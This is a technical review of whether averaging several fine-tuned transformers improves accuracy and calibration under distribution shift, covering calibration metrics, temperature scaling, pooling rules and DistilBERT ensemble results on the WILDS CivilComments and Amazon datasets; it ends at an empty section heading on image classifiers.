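# Do ensembles of fine-tuned transformers improve accuracy and calibration under distribution shift?

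## Fine-tuned ensembles, distribution shift and how calibration is measured

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Researchers have known for decades that an ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than a typical member. Neural networks also assign a probability to each answer, and these probabilities are often too high. In experiments from about 2017, averaging several networks seemed to correct much of this excess, even on data unlike the training data. Those experiments trained every network from scratch. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are usually fine-tuned instead, which means that a developer takes an already trained network and adjusts it for the final task. An ensemble of fine-tuned transformers might not keep the advantage, because its members start out as near copies of each other.

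### Two runs of one recipe

A transformer turns text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token from the tokens around it. BERT, a Google model from 2018, set the pattern for training transformers in two stages. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pretrained the network on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Much of this stage consisted of hiding 15% of the tokens and training the network to fill them in, which needs no human labels. The resulting weights were saved as a checkpoint. To fine-tune the checkpoint for a task such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, they added one output layer with random weights and trained the whole network on labelled examples. Each of their fine-tuning results took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's AI processors. Because pretraining takes far more compute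 than fine-tuning, an ensemble takes much less compute to build if the network is pretrained once and the shared checkpoint is fine-tuned several times.

Two such runs can produce different models even when they use the same training procedure, because the new output layer starts from different random weights and the training examples arrive in a different order. The fine-tuning seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines both.

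In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, changing only the random seeds, to measure how much they affect results. Of the network's 340 million weights, only the 2,048 in the output layer started at random values. On the three smaller tasks, they combined each of 25 sets of starting weights with each of 25 data orders and found that weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation in results. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has only 2,500 training examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across all runs, partly because some runs collapsed and did little better than always guessing the most common label. On SST, a film-review task with 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points.

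Runs with the same accuracy can disagree about individual items. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds...*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task and measured how often two runs gave the same answer to a test item. On film reviews, two runs agreed 98% of the time. On BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), accuracy stayed close to 85%, but two runs disagreed on about 5% of questions. Agreement fell to 79% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and to 72% on one version of RTE. Failed runs probably lowered that last figure a lot, since accuracy there had a standard deviation of 18 points.

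These disagreements are the raw material of an ensemble, because averaging identical predictions changes nothing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give the usual rule for combining M members, which is the plain mean of their probabilities:

p(y | x) = (1/M) × [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

Here p₁(y | x) is the probability that member 1 assigns to label y for input x. If three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to a comment being toxic, the ensemble's probability is their average, 0.7. Some researchers average the members' raw scores instead, but this is much less common.

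### When the test data differ

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The difference between the two sources is called distribution shift. The simplest case is a new source of text, as when a company trains a sentiment classifier on film reviews and then runs it on posts about restaurants. The vocabulary, slang and text length change, but "positive" still means the same thing.

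Shift can also come from a change in who writes the text. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts like those that deployed systems face. In its dataset of Amazon product reviews, the test reviews come from customers absent from the training set. In CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the comments are grouped by the demographic identities they mention. *WILDS* describes the training data in both cases as a mixture of groups, where each group d has its own distribution P_d and a weight q_d. The weights change at test time. A new customer is a group whose training weight was zero, whereas every group in CivilComments appears in training, some of them rarely.

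The mix of labels can also change on its own. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this label shift and gives the example of diagnosing a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a set of symptoms is ten times as likely in ill people as in healthy ones. When 5% of patients have the disease, someone with those symptoms has a 34% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share of ill patients to 30%, that chance rises to 81%. A classifier trained before the epidemic still outputs about 34%, the kind of underestimate that *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) describes.

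### Scoring answers and scoring confidence

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group, so benchmarks like WILDS often report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its worst-group accuracy was 32.8%. The Amazon task instead uses the accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile, presumably because the lowest accuracy among thousands of customers would be mostly noise.

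Accuracy does not depend on the model's confidence, but log loss and the Brier score do, and lower is better for both. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the truth is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. With two labels, a probability of 0.9 on the correct one gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and 0.01 on the correct one gives 1.96. Some authors divide the Brier score by the number of labels, which makes it a thousand times smaller on a thousand-label task.

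Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that log loss can put too much weight on very small probabilities, while the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Both scores also depend on both accuracy and how good the confidence estimates are, so a better score alone does not show which of the two improved.

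Calibration isolates the confidence part. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a model is calibrated if, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model falls short of this. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, ignore the sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Here are ten invented predictions from a two-label classifier, in bins of width 0.1 (the empty bins drop out):

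| Bin | Confidence and outcome | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 right, 0.94 wrong, 0.92 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.76 wrong, 0.74 right, 0.72 wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.58 right, 0.52 right | 0.55 | 1.00 | +0.45 |

ECE = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.27

An ECE of 0.27 is very bad, but the number gives no direction. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, therefore also report a signed ECE, which keeps the minus signs. For these predictions it is −0.08 − 0.10 + 0.09 = −0.09, and the negative sign means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel, which is why they report it next to the ordinary ECE. (The signed version is just overall accuracy minus overall mean confidence, here 0.70 − 0.79, whatever the bins.)

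ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Putting all ten predictions into one bin lowers it from 0.27 to 0.09. Ovadia and colleagues stress that it is also not a proper scoring rule. For example, if half of all reviews are positive, a model that always answers "50% positive" is perfectly calibrated but can't tell positive reviews from negative ones. A low ECE therefore means little without accuracy, log loss or the Brier score.

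### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence with much less compute than an ensemble, so anyone arguing for ensembles has to take it into account. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, before applying softmax. For example, logits of 3 and 0 give the first label a probability of 0.95, but with T = 2 they become 1.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.82. Accuracy stays the same because the ranking of the labels doesn't change.

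A developer chooses T by minimising log loss on labelled examples held out from training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this search is easy because the loss is convex in 1/T, with a unique minimum as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the fit pushes T towards zero and confidence towards certainty, which is a danger with small held-out sets. They also show that the method works without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. This is useful for ensembles, whose averaged output is already a set of probabilities.

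Fitting a single number, the temperature, can greatly reduce calibration error. Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one image classifier with a hundred categories, and from 8.0% to 4.1% on a collection of news articles. However, they assumed that the held-out examples and the test data come from the same distribution. Under shift, a temperature that suited the old data may be wrong for the new data.

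### Why ensembles looked like the answer

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed what became the standard method. It trains several copies of a network (five by default) on the full training set, each with its own random starting weights and data order, and averages their probabilities. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, one network got 22.2% of images wrong, five together 19.1% and ten together 18.7%. Log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then to 0.79, so most of the gain came from the first five networks.

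They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, where no answer could be right. As the ensemble grew, it spread its probability more evenly over the ten digits, which is the behaviour one would want. The usual explanation was that members trained on the same examples give similar answers near those examples, while little constrains them elsewhere. On strange inputs they should therefore disagree, and an average of conflicting predictions is less confident. (Averaging also lowers log loss relative to the members' average for purely mathematical reasons, on any data.)

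Ovadia and colleagues put this to a broad test in 2019. They compared ensembles of ten networks with temperature scaling and several other methods on images, text and advertising data, and made the shift progressively worse. For CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. For Criteo, a dataset of ad clicks, they replaced a growing share of the category codes at random. The median ECE over the shifted test sets came out as follows:

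| Shifted data | Single network | Same, with temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

On the images, temperature scaling recovered part of the lost calibration and the ensemble recovered more. The medians understate the difference under heavy distortion. At the 75th percentile for CIFAR-10, ECE was 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 with the ensemble, though at the 25th percentile temperature scaling had the slightly lower error (0.022 against 0.031). Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on the distorted images. The text experiment sorted newsgroup posts with a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. There, only the ensemble was consistently less certain on posts from unfamiliar newsgroups.

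Ensembles did best on most measures and most datasets, five members gave most of the benefit, and for some years this was the standard result to cite. On Criteo, however, the ensemble's ECE was no better than a single network's, though its Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385), and on handwritten digits another method did best.

Each member in those experiments started with its own random weights in every layer. Members fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint start with almost all their weights in common, and Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this can lead them to converge on the same solution. If they do, they will tend to make the same mistakes with the same confidence, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The disagreements that Zhou and colleagues counted give some reason to doubt that the members become identical, but they were counted on test data much like the training data.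 Does the 2019 result hold when every member starts from the same pretrained weights?

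## What averaging does to error and confidence

Some effects of averaging follow from arithmetic alone and hold for any group of models on any data. Others depend on how often the models make the same mistakes, and fine-tuning them all from one checkpoint could change that.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Suppose three members give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

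| | Probability of correct label | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.32 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the members' scores | | 0.607 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.32 |

The ensemble beats the members' mean on both scores, and it would do so with any other numbers, as long as the members differ. The reason is Jensen's inequality: the value of a convex function at an average is never higher than the average of its values. Minus the logarithm is convex, because it climbs more and more steeply as the probability falls towards zero. Member 3 therefore loses more by being 0.3 below the average than member 1 gains by being 0.3 above it. In symbols, where pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the correct label:

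−log[(p₁ + … + p_M)/M] ≤ (1/M) × [−log p₁ − … − log p_M]

Abe and colleagues point out that the same holds for the Brier score. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the spread, here 0.607 − 0.511 = 0.096. Since the inequality holds for every item, it also holds for the total over any test set, in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

For the Brier score, the size of the gain has a simple formula. Let qᵢ be member i's probability for some label, q̄ the average over members, and y the truth (1 or 0). Write qᵢ − y as (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero, which leaves:

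(q̄ − y)² = mean of (qᵢ − y)² − mean of (qᵢ − q̄)²

Krogh and Vedelsby proved this in 1994 for models that predict a number, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. Summed over the labels, the last term is the variance of the members' predictions. In the example it is 0.06 for each label, or 0.12 in total, which equals 0.44 − 0.32. Because the variance doesn't depend on the correct answer, a developer could compute the Brier gain over the average member on posts from a new source without labelling them, though this would not show how good either score is.

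More variance does not by itself make a better ensemble. If member 3 gave the correct label a probability of 0 instead of 0.3, the variance would rise from 0.12 to 0.28, but the members' mean Brier score would rise from 0.44 to 0.78 and the ensemble's from 0.32 to 0.50. Wood and colleagues therefore argue against maximising diversity and treat it as one side of a trade-off. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) conclude in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that the best training settings for a single model may not be best for the ensemble, because slightly worse members that differ more can produce a better averaged prediction.

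The guarantee compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best member can still do better. In the table, member 1 has a log loss of 0.105, against the ensemble's 0.511. The guarantee is also weak when one fine-tuning run fails. If two runs have a log loss of 0.3 on a test set and a failed one has 1.2, Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the ensemble's log loss is no worse than 0.6. A developer could discard the failed run, or keep only the run that does best on held-out data, but that run may not be the best once the data shifts.

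### Accuracy

Accuracy has no such guarantee, because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose there are two labels, and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. Two members are right, but the average is 0.4, so the ensemble is wrong. If the probabilities are instead 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, two members are wrong, but the average is 0.6, so the ensemble is right. Ensembles usually gain accuracy in practice, so the second case must be more common, but the arithmetic doesn't require it. Wood and colleagues note that the error rate has no decomposition like the one for the Brier score, and that the effect of disagreement on the error rate depends on the correct labels.

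*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the error rate of majority voting, a close relative of averaging in which each member casts one vote for its top label. It proves that, in the worst case, the vote is wrong twice as often as the average member. For example, if 50 of 101 members are never wrong and the other 51 all give the same wrong labels on the same 10% of items, the average error is about 5%. But the 51 win the vote on those items, so the ensemble's error is 10%.

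To exclude such cases they introduced a condition called competence. For each item, let W be the share of members that get it wrong. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2:

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

With t = 0.3, for example, items that between 30% and 50% of members get wrong must be at least as common as items that 50% to 70% get wrong. Theisen and colleagues proved that a vote among the members of a competent ensemble is at least as accurate as the average member. How much more accurate depends on two ratios:

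- Ensemble improvement rate (EIR) = (average member's error − vote's error) / average member's error
- Disagreement-error ratio (DER) = share of items on which two randomly drawn members disagree / average member's error

For a competent ensemble and K labels, they proved that

DER ≥ EIR ≥ [2(K − 1) × DER − (3K − 4)] / K

With two labels, the lower bound is DER − 1. The RoBERTa runs that Zhou and colleagues compared on BoolQ were wrong about 15% of the time, and two runs disagreed on about 5% of questions, so the DER is about one third. By the upper bound, a vote among such runs can remove at most a third of the errors, which would reduce the error rate to 10%. The lower bound is negative here, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

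Theisen and colleagues then measured both ratios on real ensembles and found that models that fit their training data perfectly gain much less from voting. For CIFAR-10 they trained ensembles of five image networks and varied the width of the network and the batch size. Wherever the DER fell below 1, every member had zero training error, and the improvement was clearly smaller than for networks that still made mistakes on the training set. (Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were an exception. A tree stops growing once it fits the data, and the forests kept their gains.)

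They also fine-tuned 25 BERT models, each pretrained with a different seed, on seven language tasks with small training sets relative to the size of the model. The DER was below 1 on all seven tasks, and the improvement was low. These members did not share a checkpoint, so the result is discouraging for members that do. The theorem does not imply the low improvement, though, since a DER of 0.8 would still allow a vote to remove 80% of the errors. Competence failed slightly on two of the seven tasks, possibly because of noise in small test sets. It held on all the distorted versions of CIFAR-10 that they tried, which is some evidence that voting remains safe under shift.

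### Confidence

An ensemble's confidence is the probability it gives to its top label. No member gives that label more probability than it gives its own top label, so the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the members' mean confidence. In the first example, the members' confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, where the 0.7 is member 3's probability for the wrong label. Their mean is 0.73, while the ensemble's confidence is 0.6.

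When all members choose the same label, the ensemble chooses it too, and its confidence equals the members' average confidence. Averaging therefore changes accuracy and mean confidence only on items where the members' top labels differ. On these items, the ensemble is less confident than its members are on average, and usually more accurate.

Whether this improves calibration depends on how the members are calibrated to begin with. Here are two invented ensembles, in which averaging adds two points of accuracy and removes four points of confidence:

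| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident members | 80% | 90% | −10 points |
| Their ensemble | 82% | 86% | −4 points |
| Calibrated members | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Their ensemble | 82% | 76% | +6 points |

The first ensemble is better calibrated than its members and the second is worse. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) proves that the second outcome is unavoidable if the members are calibrated and averaging improves accuracy. Suppose the members and the ensemble are all calibrated, meaning that each one's overall accuracy equals its mean confidence. The ensemble's accuracy then equals its confidence, which is at most the members' mean confidence, which equals their mean accuracy. A calibrated ensemble of calibrated members therefore can't be more accurate than its members are on average. When Wu and Gales used temperature scaling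 to calibrate the members of three image ensembles on CIFAR-100, all three ensembles were underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, reached the same conclusion in a different way. For two labels, they measured overconfidence as the mean squared error of the probability p minus the mean of p(1 − p), which is the expected squared error if p is correct. The difference is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging lowers this difference by twice the variance of the members' probabilities, so calibrated members that differ at all produce an underconfident ensemble, and the more they differ, the more underconfident it is.

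This also happens outside constructed examples. Rahaman and Thiery trained image networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. When they used one method to draw twenty models from a single trained network, ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 4.9% for the individual models to 9.1% for their average. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, found that its ensembles had a higher ECE than almost all of their members, although the ensembles were still fairly well calibrated.

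Averaging calibrated forecasts can make them less calibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a small example. Two members each give a positive label a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common. When both give 0.75, the label is always positive. When both give 0.25, it never is, and when they differ, it is positive half the time. Each member is perfectly calibrated. Of the items to which it gives 0.75, half are certain to be positive and the rest have an even chance, so 75% are positive. But the average is 0.75 only when both members give 0.75, and then the label is always positive. Because the members have different evidence, their agreement should raise confidence above what either gives alone, but an average can't be higher than both forecasts.

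Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show how far an average can fall below the correct probability. If two sources have independent evidence about a question with even prior odds, and both report 0.8, their average is 0.8 but the correct probability is 0.94. Averaging is the right rule when only one of the sources applies to the case and nobody knows which. Ensemble members fine-tuned on the same examples from one checkpoint have little independent evidence, so averaging them should usually understate the probability by less than in this example.

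Ensemble members are more likely to be overconfident under distribution shift. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were more overconfident on test images further from the training images. An ensemble can therefore be underconfident on familiar data but overconfident on unfamiliar data, where lowering its confidence further would improve calibration. Fitting a temperature to the averaged probabilities can correct the underconfidence, but it also raises confidence on the unfamiliar data.

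### Averaging log probabilities

Averaging the members' probabilities is called arithmetic or linear pooling. The main alternative, geometric or logarithmic pooling, averages their logarithms, exponentiates the averages, and rescales the results to sum to one. Averaging the members' logits before the softmax gives the same result.

Arithmetic and geometric pooling often give similar results. For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues get 0.55 with arithmetic pooling and 0.57 with geometric pooling. They also prove that with two members and two labels, both rules always choose the same label. The rules differ most when one member gives a label almost no probability. For 0.75, 0.80 and 0.01, arithmetic pooling gives 0.52 but geometric pooling gives 0.33, because one member's near-certainty outweighs the other two members' estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers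 this sensitivity a merit, since a forecaster who gives an outcome a very low probability may have a good reason. The same sensitivity is a drawback if that member is just overconfident.

Geometric pooling also guarantees a log loss no higher than the members' mean. Take the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each label, and call the sum of these means Z. Z is at most 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means sum to 1. Dividing each geometric mean by Z gives the pooled probabilities, whose log loss is lower than the members' mean by −log Z. In the first example, the geometric means are 0.545 and 0.304, so Z is 0.849, the pooled probability of the correct label is 0.64, and the gain is 0.164. This gain would be the same if the other label were correct, whereas the gain from arithmetic pooling would rise from 0.096 to 0.276. *Scaling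 Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) mainly uses the geometric version of spread, partly because it depends only on the predictions.

The limit on confidence does not apply to geometric pooling. Suppose one member gives three labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. The arithmetic pool leaves the first label at 0.50, but the geometric pool raises it to 0.78, because each of the other two labels gets only 0.01 from one of the members. Geometric pooling is therefore less prone to underconfidence, but it also does less to correct overconfident members.

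Neither averaging logits nor averaging probabilities is better everywhere. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports higher accuracy from averaging logits at every ensemble size from two to eight. However, the models in its ensembles took different kinds of input, such as sound and video, so their predictions were based on more independent evidence than those of several fine-tuned copies of one text model.

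### Errors that members share

All of these effects grow with disagreement, and members disagree less when their errors are correlated. Suppose that each member's error on an item has variance σ² and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of M members is then

[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Averaging M members with correlation ρ reduces the variance by a fraction (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M). With ρ = 0.3, five members cut it by 56%. With ρ = 0.9, they cut it by only 8%, and even an unlimited number of members could not cut it by more than 10%. Five members always give 80% of the largest possible reduction, which fits the earlier finding that five give most of the benefit. Adding more members therefore does little to make up for high correlation.

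A member's error depends on its pretraining run, the labelled examples and its fine-tuning seed. If these contributions add up, ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the sources the members share. Networks trained from scratch on the same data share only that data, while members fine-tuned from the same checkpoint also share the pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

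Researchers often describe this as a landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height. A basin is a region of low loss without ridges inside it. To check whether models A and B are in the same basin, one can measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. If it rises well above the loss at both ends, there is a barrier between them. According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2020 that image models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint had no barrier between them, while models trained from scratch did, even if they started from the same random weights. A likely reason is that the pretrained weights are already close to a good solution and fine-tuning takes fairly few, small steps, so no run moves far enough to leave the basin.

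Text models don't always behave this way. Juneja and colleagues compared BERT models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with only the fine-tuning seed changed. On each of three tasks, the models fell into distinct clusters, with barriers between clusters but not within them. One task, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Models in one cluster relied on shared words, which leads to mistakes on pairs like "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat". Models in the other cluster paid more attention to sentence structure. The difference showed up mainly on test sentences designed to defeat such shortcuts. Longer training did not move models out of the middle of a cluster. An ensemble of five fine-tuned BERTs could therefore contain both kinds, or five models that all use the same shortcut.

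Models in the same basin can still differ. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports ensembles built within a single basin that came increasingly close to the accuracy of ordinary ones, despite what it describes as a common belief that members from one basin are too similar to be worth combining. Other researchers have tried to push members out of the basin during fine-tuning. Still, shared training reduces the differences between members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that split off from a common run at different points, and found that later splits produced a smaller spread. They expect the same problem to limit ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices trained on top of frozen pretrained weights.

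Averaging cannot remove an error that all members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write the average member's avoidable loss as the sum of the spread and the ensemble's remaining avoidable loss. Only the spread shows up as disagreement. In the diagnosis example, five classifiers that a hospital trained before the epidemic might give probabilities between 33% and 35% for a patient whose chance of having the disease is now 81%. Their average is 34%, and their close agreement does not reveal the error.

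## Toxic-comment and product-review classifiers

Seligmann and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether fine-tuned ensembles keep their advantage under shift. Averaging several fine-tuned copies of one transformer made almost no difference on two text datasets, but the same procedure gave large gains on three image datasets. The image models also started from a shared checkpoint, so that can't by itself explain the failure on text.

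### The two text datasets

Both text datasets come from WILDS. CivilComments holds about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it counted as toxic. Koh and colleagues used 269,038 comments for training and 133,782 for testing, and no article has comments in both sets. They score a classifier separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), which gives 16 overlapping groups. Without this split, a classifier could look equally accurate on two identities while it flagged harmless comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other.

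Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. It classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in the group where it did worst. Toxic comments are a minority of the training data, and the classifier missed many of them. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% but lowered average accuracy to 89.8%. A good part of the error in the worst group therefore comes from the mix of labels in the training data, which every ensemble member shares.

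The Amazon task is to predict a rating of one to five stars from the text of a review. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 customers, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other customers, 75 from each. DistilBERT predicted 71.9% of the ratings correctly, but only 53.8% for the customer at the 10th percentile. If all customers were equally hard to predict, chance variation would have put that customer at 65.4%, so some customers' reviews are harder to predict than others'. The shift to new customers had a milder effect, since average accuracy was 74.7% on new reviews by customers from the training set.

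### Ensembles of DistilBERT

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT five times on CivilComments and six times on Amazon, each time with a different seed. They then built five ensembles for each dataset by leaving out a different run each time, so each ensemble had four members on CivilComments and five on Amazon. Any two ensembles for the same dataset share most of their members, so their results vary less than those of independently trained ensembles would, and the published confidence intervals for ensembles are probably too narrow.

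| | Accuracy | ECE | Signed ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group: one model | 42.0% | 0.353 | −0.353 | 1.455 |
| CivilComments, worst group: ensemble | 41.9% | 0.349 | −0.349 | 1.416 |
| CivilComments, all comments: one model | 91.6% | 0.012 | −0.012 | 0.207 |
| CivilComments, all comments: ensemble | 91.6% | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.204 |
| Amazon, new customers: one model | 65.5% | 0.067 | −0.067 | 0.815 |
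| Amazon, new customers: ensemble | 65.9% | 0.058 | −0.058 | 0.800 |

For the Amazon customer at the 10th percentile, a single model and the ensemble each classified 34 of 75 reviews correctly (45.3%). This measure moves in steps of 1.3 points, so it could easily miss a gain as small as the 0.4 points in average accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles of transformers were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. The Amazon ensemble was slightly less overconfident than its members, but the improvement is too small to matter much in practice.

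Signed ECE is accuracy minus mean confidence, so mean confidence can be calculated from the table. In the worst group of CivilComments, it was 77.3% for a single model and 76.8% for the ensemble, although both were wrong more often than right. On Amazon, it fell from 72.2% for a single model to 71.7% for the ensemble. Averaging lowers confidence only where the members choose different labels, so a drop of half a point means that they rarely disagreed or were close to undecided when they did.

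If the usual argument for ensembles is right, their members should also disagree more on unfamiliar data. On Amazon, the spread barely increased, from 0.013 for customers in the training set to 0.015 for new ones. This is weak evidence against the argument because the shift is mild, but it does mean that the ensemble gave no special protection on reviews from new customers.

Seligmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with other kinds of ensemble members. One kind randomly switched off parts of the network (dropout) at test time as well as in training, and averaged the resulting predictions. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 32.6% for both a single model of this kind and an ensemble of them. Another kind used SWAG, which saves the weights at several points late in training, fits a normal distribution to them, and averages the predictions of weights drawn from it. The researchers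 name SWAG as one of the best-calibrated methods, but it lowered confidence on comments generally. In the worst group, where the ordinary model was badly overconfident, a single SWAG model reduced ECE from 0.353 to 0.197. On all comments together, where the ordinary model was well calibrated, the SWAG model was underconfident and ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.152.

### A variational last layer

The largest gains in accuracy came from Bayes by Backprop, which Seligmann and colleagues applied only to the last layer of the text models. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. Each training step draws weights at random from these distributions, and a penalty keeps the distributions from moving too far from a standard normal. To make a prediction, the model draws ten sets of weights and averages the results. Training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning,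 compared with five times as long for an ensemble of five models.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group: one variational model | 53.7% | 0.362 | 2.192 |
| CivilComments, worst group: ensemble of them | 52.5% | 0.338 | 1.801 |
| CivilComments, all comments: one variational model | 91.8% | 0.056 | 0.333 |
| CivilComments, all comments: ensemble of them | 92.2% | 0.041 | 0.265 |
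| Amazon, new customers: one variational model | 69.5% | 0.154 | 0.898 |
| Amazon, new customers: ensemble of them | 70.9% | 0.105 | 0.748 |

One variational model gained about 12 points of accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning in the worst group of CivilComments and 7 points for the Amazon customer at the 10th percentile (52.7%). However, it was more overconfident on both datasets and had a higher log loss, so it is a worse choice for anyone who needs trustworthy probabilities.

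The gain in accuracy also looks smaller next to the original WILDS results. The ordinary DistilBERT that Koh and colleagues trained scored 56.0% and 53.8% on the same two measures, slightly more than the variational model. The ordinary models of Seligmann and colleagues scored only 42.0% and 45.3%, and the reason is unclear. Seligmann and colleagues trained for three passes through CivilComments, where Koh and colleagues allowed up to five, but on Amazon they trained for longer than Koh and colleagues did and their models still scored lower. Weaker regularisation on CivilComments helped their ordinary model but did not bring it level with the variational one. The null result is harder to trust because it concerns ensemble members that were weaker than the standard baseline.

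On Amazon, the ensemble of variational models gained 1.4 points of average accuracy, and its ECE fell by a third. Its spread was 0.150, ten times that of the ordinary ensemble. On all of CivilComments, the spread was 0.068, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary ensemble. The variational and ordinary members had the same architecture and training data, and started from the same pretrained DistilBERT weights.

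### Image classifiers from a shared checkpoint

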